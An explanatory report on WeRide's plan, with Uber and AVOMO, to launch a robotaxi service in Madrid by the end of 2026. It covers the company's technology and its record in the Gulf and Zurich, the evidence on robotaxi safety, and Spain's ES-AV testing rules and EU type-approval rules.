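# WeRide's plan to launch a robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026

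## What was announced, and who is involved

WeRide, a Chinese self-driving technology company, plans to open a robotaxi service in Madrid by the end of 2026. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers book for rides, with or without an employee on board. WeRide's partners are Uber, the American ride-hailing company, whose app would take the bookings, and AVOMO, a Spanish firm that would run the cars day to day.

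The companies announced the project in June 2026, and WeRide repeated its target in October. *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026), an article for the car-industry site Gasgoo, reported that WeRide planned to start "what it says will be Spain's first commercial Robotaxi service" by the end of the year. The article added that the launch "remains subject to the completion of operational preparations and applicable regulatory requirements".

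In early December the service had not opened. WeRide was testing cars in Madrid with an employee on board, under a permit that Spain's traffic authority issued in September. Luis Miguel Torres, a regional transport official, expected the first passenger rides in the first quarter of 2027, according to *В Мадриде рассчитывают запустить роботакси для пассажиров в первом квартале 2027 года*, a 1 December report by Noticia, a Russian-language site about Spain.

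### The wording of the target

The October date depends on operational preparation and regulatory requirements. The companies largely control the preparation, which includes mapping streets, checking routes and training staff, but they cannot control how quickly public authorities act. WeRide did not list the steps involved in either condition, so it is unclear from the statement how much remained to be done.

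The same proviso had appeared a month earlier, when the companies announced their test permit in September. They expected commercial operations by the end of 2026 if they finished their preparations and reached the necessary operational and regulatory milestones, according to TNW's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit for Level 4 self-driving* (2026). Headlines tended to omit this condition. For example, 新浪汽车's *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照 Robotaxi商业化服务年内上线* (2026), a Chinese version of the announcement, says in its headline that the commercial service will go live within the year, and gives the proviso several paragraphs later. The traffic authority was more cautious and warned that getting from testing to market would be a long process, according to Lamor's *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta* (2026).

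A "commercial" service is one in which members of the public can book and pay for a ride. It could still have only a handful of cars in a few districts, or an employee in every car ready to take the controls. In June the companies spoke of a "commercial robotaxi pilot", or limited trial, without giving a precise launch date, fleet size or fare, as TNW's *WeRide and Uber take their robotaxi partnership to Madrid* noted. By October the reported target no longer included the word "pilot", although the companies had not announced a larger opening fleet.

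### How much of the driving the car does

Engineers and regulators usually describe self-driving systems on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 a system could drive anywhere a competent person could. The scale classifies systems by how they divide the work between person and machine, not by how well they drive.

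At **Level 2** the system steers and controls the speed, but the human remains the driver and must watch the road throughout. In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first European country to approve one such system, Tesla's FSD Supervised, TNW reported. At **Level 3** the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At **Level 4** the system does all the driving within set limits, without needing a human to take over. If it meets a situation it cannot handle, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. For example, WeRide's cars in Abu Dhabi and Dubai carry paying passengers with no safety driver, according to IAA Mobility's *WeRide and Uber Plan Their First Joint Robotaxi Project in Europe* (2026).

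The "set limits" in the definition of Level 4 are called the **operating domain**, meaning the area, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the developer has designed the system to drive. A car may be at Level 4 on the avenues of one district in dry weather but not on a mountain road in snow, so the label means little until the developer states the domain. Because the domain covers a specific area, a company with robotaxis in one city has to map the streets of the next city and drive the routes repeatedly to check that the system copes with the local junctions, signs and driving habits.

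The companies have described the domain for Madrid only loosely. The tests were to cover high-demand areas of Greater Madrid, and the later expansion is to reach "core urban areas". Neither description makes clear whether a robotaxi could pick up residents at their door or take them to the airport.

A **safety operator** is a trained employee in the car who watches the system and can take control. The companies also call this person a "vehicle specialist". Madrid's service is to begin with safety operators on board because Spanish rules currently require them, according to Xinhua's *China's WeRide to launch commercial robotaxi pilot service in Madrid* (2026).

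From outside, a Level 4 car with a safety operator looks much like a Level 2 car with a driver, but the systems are designed differently. A Level 2 system needs the driver's attention to work safely. A Level 4 system should be able to drive without help inside its operating domain, and the operator is there in case it does not. A passenger who completes a supervised ride without incident cannot tell whether the car would have managed with the front seats empty. Judging that would require knowing how often operators took control and what would have happened if they had not.

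**Remote assistance** becomes important once the operator leaves the car. When a car can't determine how to proceed, for instance because a delivery lorry is blocking its lane, it sends a request to staff in a control room. They look at the camera images and confirm a way round or suggest another route, but the car still does the steering and braking. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers the car over a data link. A fleet with no operators on board can therefore still need many staff, and its costs depend heavily on how many cars each of them can look after.

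### Tests, supervised rides and driverless rides

The Madrid plan passes through three stages, and public statements often run them together.

| Stage | Who is in the car | Can the public book? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Safety operator, no paying passengers | No | Under way |
| Supervised commercial service | Safety operator and passengers | Yes | Target: end of 2026 |
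| Driverless commercial service | Passengers only | Yes | Planned for later, no date given |

The companies aim to launch a supervised commercial service by the end of 2026. They have not set a date for the next stage. They intend to add hundreds of vehicles as the fleet meets performance milestones, and then move to driverless rides across the central districts, TNW reported in June.

The word "driverless" causes most of the confusion. Read strictly, none of the plans published for Madrid promised a car without an employee in it by the end of 2026. In Xinhua's June coverage, WeRide's founder and chief executive, Han Xu, speaks of "launching driverless robotaxis in Madrid", but according to the same article, safety operators will stay in the vehicles during the first phase. News headlines have used the word just as freely, including *Madrid to launch driverless taxis in 2026* (Thykjaer, 2026),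 which followed an announcement by Uber in February.

### The three companies

**WeRide** was founded in 2017 and is based in Guangzhou, in southern China. It is listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, and TNW describes it as the first publicly traded robotaxi company. For Madrid, it supplies the driving technology and the vehicle, a van-type robotaxi called the GXR.

In September, WeRide said it did business in more than 60 cities in 13 countries, but that figure covers its self-driving buses, delivery vans and street sweepers as well as its robotaxis. Madrid was to be only the 12th city in the world with WeRide robotaxis, according to Gasgoo's *WeRide Partners with Uber to Enter Spain, Will Launch Robotaxi Service* (2026). The robotaxi count is the better guide to the company's experience with the kind of service it plans to launch in Madrid.

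WeRide says it holds autonomous-driving permits in nine countries, which Sina Auto (新浪汽车) lists as China, Spain, Switzerland, Belgium, France, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Some coverage has called these "driverless permits", but the Spanish one, at least, covers tests with a specialist in every car. The total is therefore a poor guide to where WeRide may run cars with nobody on board.

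WeRide describes its approach abroad as "asset-light", meaning that it provides the technology while partners own the fleet and run it day to day. This lets a developer enter a new country without buying hundreds of cars or building depots there, but it also makes the developer dependent on its partners. To launch in Madrid on time, WeRide needs AVOMO's staff and Uber's software to be ready too.

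**Uber** brings the customers. It sold its self-driving division in 2020 and has since built its robotaxi business on agreements with companies that develop the technology. In Tokyo it is preparing a pilot with the British developer Wayve and the carmaker Nissan. In Zagreb it works with the Chinese developer Pony.ai and the Croatian company Verne, which launched Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in April 2026. Uber depends less on any single developer than WeRide does on Uber, because it can offer passengers whichever cars are ready in a given city.

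The agreement between the two covers 15 cities. Madrid is the fourth, and the other 11 are due by 2030. The two expect to deploy tens of thousands of vehicles worldwide, including 20 in the first phase in Madrid.

**AVOMO** is the autonomous-vehicle division of Moove Cars Group, a Spanish mobility company. A fleet operator charges, cleans, repairs, and inspects driverless cars, and retrieves any that get stranded. AVOMO will also oversee regulatory compliance in Madrid, according to Xinhua, which gives it a direct role in meeting one of the two conditions on the launch.

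AVOMO already runs Uber's autonomous fleets in the US cities of Austin and Atlanta, with around 400 vehicles and more than 200 staff. Uber opened its robotaxi services in both cities in 2025 with cars from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. AVOMO's work there is good evidence that it can keep a large robotaxi fleet on the road, but little evidence of how WeRide's system will drive in Madrid.

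### The public bodies with a say

Spain's national traffic authority, the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), uses a framework called ES-AV to decide whether an automated vehicle may use public roads. The regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, sets the rules for carrying paying passengers in taxis and in hire cars with a driver. Most Uber rides run under the hire-car licence, known as VTC. The city council, the Ayuntamiento de Madrid, issues taxi licences and manages the city's streets, including where vehicles may stop and park.

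A DGT testing permit therefore covers the vehicles, while other rules govern the sale of rides. The region has more power over those rules. Comunidad de Madrid (2024) announced the first regional regulation for VTC cars, a sector with about 9,000 authorisations at the time. The region's transport department had drafted it under a 1998 regional law on urban transport, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Memoria extendida del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de decreto* (2023). Regional rules also bind town councils. In an announcement on taxi reform, the Comunidad de Madrid said that councils would not be able to limit discounts on fixed-price journeys.

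The regional government also supports the project. The companies named it as a partner in June and said in September that they had worked with it on the permit. The Chinese text of the September announcement credits the support of "the Madrid government", which a reader could easily take to mean the city council. According to the Comunidad de Madrid, Jorge Rodrigo, the regional transport minister, has presented the region as a laboratory for real-world tests and spoken of rule changes that would allow autonomous vehicles to operate there.

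That enthusiasm is a reason to read the region's statements with some caution. On the day of the permit, Comunidad de Madrid (2026) announced in a headline that the region would be the first in Europe with a service of autonomous cars and taxis, although Zagreb's service had already been open for five months.

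## WeRide's technology and record before Madrid

WeRide opened its first paid robotaxi service in China in 2019, so it had about seven years of experience with passengers when it received the Spanish permit. Very little of that experience comes from the European Union. 新浪汽车 reported that the September permit was the first national authorisation in the EU for the GXR, the model WeRide is testing in Madrid. Most public figures on the car and WeRide's services come from the company's own announcements and securities filings.

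### How the GXR drives

The GXR is a van with more than 20 sensors, which cover every direction and detect objects up to 200 metres ahead, according to AutoTechInsight's *WeRide unveils new production robo-taxi GXR*. Its steering design comes from the SuperVan, an electric van made by Farizon, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. AutoTechInsight noted that the SuperVan has "steer-by-wire" technology, which sends steering commands as electrical signals. This suits a computer driver but makes backup electronics essential.

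WeRide's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists five software modules in its Level 4 vehicles: localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. In such systems, the modules run in a loop many times a second. Suppose a GXR is approaching a delivery lorry parked in its lane, with a cyclist riding just ahead.

**Localisation** determines the car's position. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, and tall buildings and tunnels make it worse. Self-driving cars therefore also measure their own movement and compare sensor readings with a high-definition map, which shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in much more detail than a phone map. WeRide uses a licensed company for mapping in China. It began mapping Madrid only with the September permit, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

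**Perception** turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as the lorry and the cyclist, each with a position and a speed. Cameras can read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and works in the dark. For the 2026 version of the GXR, WeRide and Farizon chose two lidar models from the Chinese supplier RoboSense, according to AutoTechInsight's *RoboSense's advanced digital lidar selected for WeRide and Farizon's Robotaxi GXR*. One has about a thousand beams, which gives a finer picture of distant objects.

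The 200-metre range in the launch article matters most on fast roads, such as the motorways to an airport, where the system has much less time to respond than on slow city streets. A car covers 200 metres in about 14 seconds at 50 km/h, but in six seconds at 120 km/h.

**Prediction** estimates what each road user will do next. The cyclist will probably move out to pass the lorry, but might stop behind it, and the system has to allow for both. **Planning** then chooses a path and a speed, perhaps slowing down to let the cyclist go first. **Control** converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. If the cyclist stops instead, the system makes a new plan in the next round of the loop.

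WeRide has been changing this design. WeRide (2026) told investors in March that it was "incorporating end-to-end learning", in which a single trained network does the work of several modules. Such a network can learn behaviour that engineers would struggle to write down as rules, but its mistakes are harder to explain. It is unclear from this wording how much of the modular system remains.

The company also trains and tests its software in a simulator called Genesis. WeRide's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says that Genesis compresses "millions of kilometers of road testing into days". Engineers can use a simulator to repeat rare and dangerous events, such as a child running into the road, thousands of times without risk. But the results depend on how accurately it models people's behavior, and Madrid's drivers and pedestrians may behave differently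 from those in Guangzhou or Abu Dhabi.

### When something goes wrong

A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop even if one of its parts fails. The GXR has backups in its chassis, computers and brakes, so a single fault should not disable it. A car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard, so the system may need to keep driving until it reaches the side of the road.

In July 2025 WeRide introduced a new computer for the GXR with two Nvidia Thor chips. WeRide (2025) put the computer's failure rate below 50 per billion hours of operation, or less than one failure in 20 million hours. In the same announcement, it gave an average of 120,000 to 180,000 hours between failures, which implies a rate more than 100 times higher. The lower rate may cover only dangerous faults while the higher one covers all faults, but WeRide did not explain the difference in the announcement.

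Even at the less favourable figure, computer faults would be rare in a small fleet. If the first 20 cars in Madrid ran 12 hours a day, the group would have one about every 500 to 750 days. A fleet of 2,300 cars would have one every four to seven days, so it would use the backups regularly.

WeRide has remote staff to help when the software cannot resolve a situation. In March it told investors that one person could now support 40 cars, up from 10 in 2024. At that ratio, 58 people on duty could support about 2,300 cars. The 40-car figure comes from the company's account of its business in China, and cars in a new city are likely to need help more often. WeRide provides its own remote support abroad, according to its third-quarter results.

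The annual report also refers to "remote driving scenarios" in emergencies, when staff may need live, unanonymised video of the car's surroundings. This suggests that WeRide's staff can in some cases drive a car remotely as well as assist it. The data link would then be part of the safety system, because a delay or lost connection matters much more when a person is steering remotely.

### Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh

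WeRide's service in Abu Dhabi is the closest precedent for Madrid. It has the same division of work, with a local company, Tawasul, in AVOMO's role. It also began with employees on board and later ran without them. The main dates come from Uber's (2025) announcement of the driverless service.

| Date | Step in Abu Dhabi | Months since the Uber launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | WeRide starts running robotaxis in the city | – |
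| 2023 | WeRide receives a national licence for self-driving vehicles | – |
| December 2024 | Supervised rides open on Uber | 0 |
| July 2025 | Service reaches about half of the core districts | 7 |
| October 2025 | WeRide receives a federal permit for driverless commercial service | 10 |
| 26 November 2025 | Driverless commercial service opens, starting on Yas Island | 11 |

The driverless permit therefore came ten months after the supervised launch with Uber, and the driverless service opened a month later. If Madrid's service took the same eleven months after a supervised opening at the end of December 2026, driverless rides would begin in late November 2027. If the supervised service opened in the first quarter of 2027, they would begin between December 2027 and February 2028.

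Those dates are probably optimistic, because the eleven months leave out the earlier work. WeRide had been running robotaxis in Abu Dhabi for about three years when the Uber service opened. In Madrid, it had just over three months between the test permit and the end-of-year target. The company has better software and more experience than in 2021, so it should not need another three years, but it still has to learn the city.

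WeRide also needed two approvals in Abu Dhabi. After the federal permit, the emirate's Integrated Transport Centre had to license WeRide and Tawasul before they could carry passengers without an operator. The authorities openly supported the project and granted both approvals within about two months.

WeRide said that the permit to run without an operator enabled its Abu Dhabi fleet to break even on "unit economics", meaning that each car's income covers its running costs, excluding research and head-office costs. Madrid's supervised first phase is therefore likely to lose money on each ride, which will give the partners a strong reason to move to driverless service quickly.

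The service has grown steadily since, and by November 2026 it covered most of the central districts of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. WeRide aimed to cover the rest by the end of the year. It therefore needed about two years from the Uber launch to approach full coverage of the centre, even in a city where it had worked since 2021. The early service in Madrid will probably leave out many places that passengers want to go.

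WeRide, Uber and Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority opened a paid driverless service in the city in April 2026, five months after Abu Dhabi's opened. WeRide described it in its interim results as the first of its kind in Dubai.

WeRide's status in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, is less clear. In June, Südostschweiz's *Uber plant Robotaxi-Start in Zürich* (2026) listed public rides there separately from the driverless services in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The same month, Rogerson (2026) wrote in *WeRide and Uber plan robotaxi pilot in Madrid* that Riyadh was expected to go driverless after the other two cities. A November list of WeRide's robotaxi services in 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) does not include Riyadh.

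The Gulf services show that WeRide can run a paid service on public roads, through Uber's app, without operators in the cars. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in Madrid, because much of Abu Dhabi has wide modern roads and little rain, while central Madrid has narrow old streets, delivery vans parked in traffic lanes and many pedestrians.

WeRide has more experience with dense traffic in China. Its driverless service in Guangzhou runs day and night in the Huangpu, Tianhe and Haizhu districts. In the third quarter of 2026, its robotaxis in China completed an average of 21 rides a day per vehicle. WeRide also began public rides in Singapore's Punggol district this year with Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company.

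### Zurich and the rest of Europe

In Europe, WeRide has more experience with buses than with taxis. It has run shuttle buses at the French Open tennis tournament for three years with the carmaker Renault, and it works with the French transport operator Keolis. It has a bus service in Leuven, Belgium, where it planned to remove the safety operator in the third quarter of 2026. Its buses at Zurich Airport already run without one, which WeRide describes as a European first.

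These projects have taught the company how to work with European authorities and transport operators. But driving a shuttle is easier than driving a robotaxi, because engineers can check every metre of a fixed route. A robotaxi has to handle any trip within its area, including the stops where passengers get in and out.

The most relevant European project for Madrid is in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich. In November 2025 Switzerland's Federal Roads Office gave WeRide a driverless permit for a 110-kilometre operating area there. WeRide called it the first driverless robotaxi permit in Europe for passenger service. Südostschweiz, using a report from the Swiss news agency, described it as a permit for driverless test runs. Both descriptions may refer to the same document, but the second fits later events better, because when Uber and WeRide announced a robotaxi service for the Zurich region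 seven months later, they still needed official approval for it and planned to make it fully driverless only later.

There are two robotaxi projects around Zurich, so claims that the service has opened are easy to misread. WeRide launched the first with the Swiss Federal Railways, the Swiss Transit Lab and the on-demand transport company ioki. WeRide reported more than 20,000 automated rides by the end of September 2026 in the Swiss entry of its third-quarter results. 凤凰网 was probably referring to this project when it listed the canton of Zurich among the places with a WeRide robotaxi service.

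The second project, with Uber, closely resembles the Madrid plan. Passengers would book through Uber's app, and a Zurich company called Rydera would manage the fleet. In June the partners planned to open the service in 2026, but it does not appear to have opened by late November. WeRide's results of 20 November describe the mapping in Madrid as preceding its first joint launch in Europe, which implies that Uber's Zurich service was not running either.

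WeRide's delay in Zurich suggests that its Madrid launch could also be late. WeRide had a Swiss driverless permit, local partners and experience driving in the Zurich area, but a year after getting the permit it still had no service there on Uber. It started later in Madrid, with fewer of these advantages.

Other European plans are at an earlier stage. WeRide started a programme in Slovakia in March 2026 and has begun testing buses there. It plans to open a public service in Denmark with the car-sharing company GreenMobility in the first half of 2027. WeRide's engineers will therefore have to divide their time between Madrid and several other launches.

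### Fleet size and finances

WeRide had 1,023 robotaxis worldwide in January 2026 and aimed for more than 2,600 by the end of the year. It reported only 1,125 in March, but the fleet passed 1,800 at the end of July and 2,300 at the end of October. To reach its goal, WeRide needed to add cars in November and December at roughly the same pace as in the previous three months, when it added about 500.

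About 600 of the cars were in the Middle East at the end of October, up from about 400 three months earlier. The 20 cars in Madrid's first phase are less than 1% of the worldwide fleet, so a shortage of vehicles is unlikely to delay the launch. These fleet counts do not separate driverless cars from those with an operator on board.

WeRide has since grown more dependent on its business abroad. Robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in the third quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, and more than 90% of it came from outside China. Some of that revenue may come from selling cars to partners, which the annual report lists as a source of income, so it is a poor measure of how many people are taking rides.

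The company as a whole still loses money, with a third-quarter loss of 310 million yuan on revenue of 321 million. 凤凰网 calculated that research and development spending was 1.45 times revenue. It also calculated that cash and similar holdings fell by about 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.66 billion. At that rate the money would last about 17 months, but WeRide's finance chief, Jennifer Li, said it would last more than four years under current plans.

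The two figures differ widely, but the shorter one probably overstates the problem. WeRide's operating activities used 1.32 billion yuan in 2025, and at that rate its remaining cash would last about three and a half years. The company seems unlikely to run out of money before it can open in Madrid.

### What is known about safety

WeRide has published little that would let an outsider judge how safely its cars drive. In 2025 it said that it had "safely operated" robotaxis on public roads for more than 2,000 days, but that figure doesn't account for the number of cars or crashes. The operating reviews in its August and November 2026 results cover rides, service areas and fleet size, but not distance driven or crashes.

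The annual report says that the technology significantly reduces the risk of accidents, particularly those linked to human error, and that human error contributes to 90% of traffic accidents. Even if that percentage is right, a self-driving car would not necessarily avoid 90% of crashes. Software does not get drunk or tired, but it can misread a situation that an ordinary driver would understand, and only crash data can show which effect is larger.

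Regulators' decisions offer some indirect evidence of safety. Authorities in Abu Dhabi and Dubai have let WeRide remove the operator and charge for rides, and they later allowed the services to expand, which they would be unlikely to do after a series of serious crashes. But they also want their cities to lead in this technology, and the public cannot tell from an approval how the cars compare with human drivers.

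California has long required companies with test permits to report collisions and the occasions when a driver took over, but WeRide's reports there cover a small part of its driving and none of its commercial service. The company describes its American testing as limited and "not material" to its testing overall. Its California permits allow some cars to drive with nobody on board, and since August 2024 it has been able to carry passengers in test vehicles, but it may not offer rides to the general public or charge fares. Counts of takeovers are also hard to compare, since a cautious operator on difficult streets will intervene more often than a relaxed one on easy roads.

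According to its annual report, WeRide carries compulsory traffic insurance and additional accident cover for its vehicles. It has no product liability insurance, which would cover claims over defects in the technology and which Chinese law does not require. The Madrid fleet's insurance will have to meet Spanish rules, so the Chinese arrangements do not determine who would pay after a crash there.

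The evidence on Waymo is much stronger. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) that the company's cars drove without an operator in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rates per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes whoever was at fault. They calculated the human rates from police crash records and traffic data, and adjusted them for minor injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

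Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, which is a reason for some caution, but outsiders can check much of the data because American rules require the company to report its crashes to the federal regulator. The cars have not yet driven far enough for firm conclusions about deaths, since American roads see only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

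Waymo's results show that a robotaxi can be much safer than human drivers in some cities, and how much driving it takes to prove it. They cannot be applied to WeRide, because the two companies use different sensors and software and trained their systems on different roads. They also don't show that Waymo's own cars would do as well in Madrid, where the streets and the human drivers are different.

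The Madrid service cannot provide that much evidence soon. If each of the first 20 cars drove 200 kilometres a day, they would need more than 60 years to match the distance in the Waymo study, and their early, supervised kilometres would not be comparable with Waymo's driverless ones. At the same daily rate, WeRide's worldwide fleet could cover that distance in about six and a half months, although only the driverless part would count. WeRide could therefore produce a useful comparison from Guangzhou or the Gulf long before it could from Madrid, if it published its crash and distance data and the local authorities supplied matching figures for human drivers.

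## Spanish and EU rules on when a car may drive itself

In early December 2026, Spain had a system for authorising tests of self-driving cars but had not finished the rules for their use in ordinary traffic. A robotaxi service that opened in Madrid by the end of the year would therefore almost certainly have to run under a test authorisation.

EU rules on **type approval**, the official confirmation that a model may be sold and registered, cover how a car is built, while national traffic rules cover how it may drive. A company can therefore meet the EU rules and still lack permission to run the car in Madrid.

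### Tests before ES-AV

Spain's first rules for testing automated vehicles date from 2015. The traffic authority (DGT) based its *Authorization to conduct tests or research trials of automated vehicles* on an older power to grant special permits to manufacturers, vehicle body builders and official laboratories. The law already allowed research tests, according to esmartcity.es' *Marco normativo de la DGT para hacer pruebas con vehículos autónomos* (2015), but manufacturers had begun to design vehicles that could do all the driving, and the DGT wanted a stable set of rules that would attract tests to Spain.

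A second instruction, in 2022, set the procedure and safety requirements for testing fully automated vehicles on open roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Spain* (2024). Under this instruction, the DGT chose INSIA, a university institute for car research, to check and certify test vehicles, with help from the Galician technology centre CTAG.

ES-AV replaced the 2022 instruction in 2025. The DGT's *Framework Programme for Safety Assessment and Technology of Automated Vehicles* (2025) attributes the change partly to technical progress, the industry's needs and new guidance from the European Commission. It also mentions new transport services that use fully automated or remotely driven vehicles, so the DGT had projects like WeRide's in mind. Manufacturers, fleet operators and software developers can all apply, so AVOMO can hold an authorisation for cars it did not build.

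An automated test vehicle needs this authorisation even when a person drives it to collect map data, which helps explain why WeRide began mapping Madrid only when it received its permit in September. The same requirement came up when Tesla published a video of a car using its driver-assistance system to cross central Madrid. According to media reports cited by the law firm WFW, Borja Carabante, the city councillor for mobility, said Tesla had neither the DGT's authorisation nor the council's permission.

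### The three phases of ES-AV

ES-AV has three phases, which differ in how mature the technology must be and how freely the cars may operate.

| | Phase 1: controlled tests | Phase 2: extensive tests | Phase 3: pre-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator in the car | Always | Always | Only if the system's design or the authorisation requires one |
| Who else may ride | The applicant's staff, technicians and mechanics | Outsiders too | Outsiders too, depending on the safety evidence |
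| Cars running at once | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
| Area | Set roads and restricted hours | Any within the system's operating domain | Any within the system's operating domain |
| Minimum insurance | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |

Applicants choose a phase and do not have to work through all three. To enter Phase 3, however, a company's system must have been through extensive tests or something similar, or have at least partial approval in the EU. Otherwise, the DGT assigns the project to an earlier phase.

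WeRide's permit lists 20 cars, twice as many as may run at once in Phase 2. This suggests that the permit is for Phase 3, although a Phase 2 permit could perhaps list 20 cars and allow only ten to run at a time. Luis A. (2026), in *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis*, found the permit in the DGT's public register under AVOMO's name and warned readers not to assume that the listed cars were already running without an operator on board.

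Spanish rules require a safety operator in the car in Phases 1 and 2. In Phase 3, a Level 4 car can run without one if the DGT agrees, perhaps with a remote safety operator instead. Xinhua's statement in June that Spanish rules require safety operators is therefore only partly right. If WeRide's permit is in Phase 3, the specialists in its cars are there because of the company's plan or the terms of its permit, and the DGT could let WeRide remove them without a change in the law.

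#### Passengers and fares

ES-AV allows members of the public to ride in test cars in the second and third phases. The DGT's *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV*, a checklist for applicants, lists "public passengers" as an example of a stage in a test plan.

It is less clear whether the companies can charge those passengers. None of the ES-AV code's ten sections mentions fares. The code covers vehicles "at any stage before they are put into service", which is hard to reconcile with a business that sells rides every day. The most natural reading is that ES-AV leaves fares to transport law. It would then allow a supervised commercial service, but only as long as the DGT continued to treat the service as a test.

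#### Getting in

An applicant can prove that its vehicle is safe enough in three ways:

- **Independent assessment.** An approved technical body examines the vehicle, its driving system and the risks of the planned tests.
- **A permit from elsewhere in the European Economic Area**, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The earlier permit must cover similar vehicles and tests.
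- **The special route.** The applicant supplies real safety data from other countries, together with an assessment, a foreign permit or, exceptionally, its own declaration. The DGT reserves this for Phases 2 and 3 and for projects with a significant impact on transport and on Spain's position in the field.

WeRide's Swiss permit would not qualify for the second route because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area. Its Gulf data could support an application under the special route, but the DGT accepts evidence only from countries with road quality, traffic levels and safety similar to Spain's. The differences between Abu Dhabi's wide avenues and central Madrid could therefore affect whether the DGT accepts the data, as well as how well the cars drive.

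The DGT has three months to decide on an application. An authorisation lasts up to two years, and the holder can renew it for further periods of the same length. The holder can't transfer it to another company, so if WeRide replaced AVOMO as its fleet operator in Madrid, the new operator would have to apply for its own. Extending the test area requires a new DGT review. Software updates require a notice describing what has changed and, if they affect the original assessment, another check of the vehicle.

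#### Reporting

The holder must tell the DGT about any crash immediately and send a detailed report within 24 hours. The report must include the car's recorded data and images from at least the 30 seconds before the crash. The DGT can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a serious incident, if the cars leave their permitted area, or if the holder keeps failing to report.

Every six months the holder must also report how far each car has driven with the system switched on, by type of road, by day and night, and in bad weather. It must list every time the system disengaged and why, along with traffic offences and any time staff had to go out and recover a car. WeRide leaves much the same figures out of its financial results.

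The public may not see the main figures from the half-yearly reports soon. If the DGT counts from the September permit, the first report will be due at the end of April 2027, after both the companies' target date and the first-quarter date the regional official gave. The DGT may then publish an extract with those figures, but it doesn't have to.

### EU type approval

The September permit, the GXR's first national approval in the EU, covers only a group of test cars in one country. It is not type approval, which covers a model and allows the manufacturer to sell it throughout the EU once the authority in one member state has granted the approval.

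The EU has had type-approval rules for Level 4 systems since 2022, when the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation covers cars that carry passengers within a defined area, as robotaxis do. The manufacturer has to show how the system drives in normal traffic, how it responds to critical situations and what it does at the edge of its operating domain. The approval authority or its technical service then checks this in traffic scenarios. It also examines how the manufacturer manages safety, because tests can't cover every situation on the road.

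The main restriction is that manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU. The European Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but more than two years later it had lifted the limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The Commission made this change in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and it took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

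The limit of 1,500 cars a year is unlikely to hold back WeRide in Madrid. The first 20 cars would use just over 1% of it, and several hundred would still fit. The limit would matter if WeRide and Uber wanted thousands of cars in several EU countries at once, because it covers all those countries together.

Another part of the March regulation does affect robotaxis. It now requires a manufacturer to make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, building or running its driving system, so that its safety management covers all of them. For the GXR, these arrangements would have to include both the Chinese factory and AVOMO's depot in Madrid.

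A worldwide standard may eventually allow larger numbers of self-driving vehicles in the EU. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It covers cars, vans, lorries and buses. The Commission would still have to change its own regulations to lift the EU's limit.

#### From a test permit to ordinary plates

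A Chinese-built robotaxi can take part in Spanish tests without EU type approval. The DGT asks applicants for a type-approval certificate only if the vehicle has one, and issues temporary plates for the tests. For ordinary registration, the GXR would need approval for both the vehicle itself, including its brakes and crash protection, and its driving system. Chinese approval does not count for either. A manufacturer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there and show that each car its factory builds matches the approved model.

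None of this would give WeRide the right to run the car in Madrid. Under the 2022 regulation, member states can still regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in local transport services, and Spain has not finished its rules for this.

### Where Spanish traffic law assumes a human driver

Spain's General Traffic Regulation, which dates from 2003, was written for cars with a person at the wheel. It forbids drivers to use headphones, hand-held phones and most screens while driving. It also requires them to be able to control their vehicle at all times and to pay constant attention to the road. When nobody is in the front seat, it is unclear who has the duty to pay attention.

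ES-AV avoids the problem by treating the safety operator as the driver, even if that person is in a control room. This works well for tests with one operator in each car, but less well for a large driverless fleet, because the code requires a remote safety operator to be ready to take full control of the car at all times. In China, each of WeRide's remote staff can support 40 cars. One person could hardly be ready to take full control of that many, so the company might need many more staff in Spain while the test rules apply.

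Since July 2022, an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has allowed an automated system to take the place of a driver if the vehicle meets the technical rules and the national law on how such vehicles operate. In December 2021, Spain's parliament gave the government the power to write that national law. The Interior Ministry is responsible for the traffic rules and the Industry Ministry for the technical requirements.

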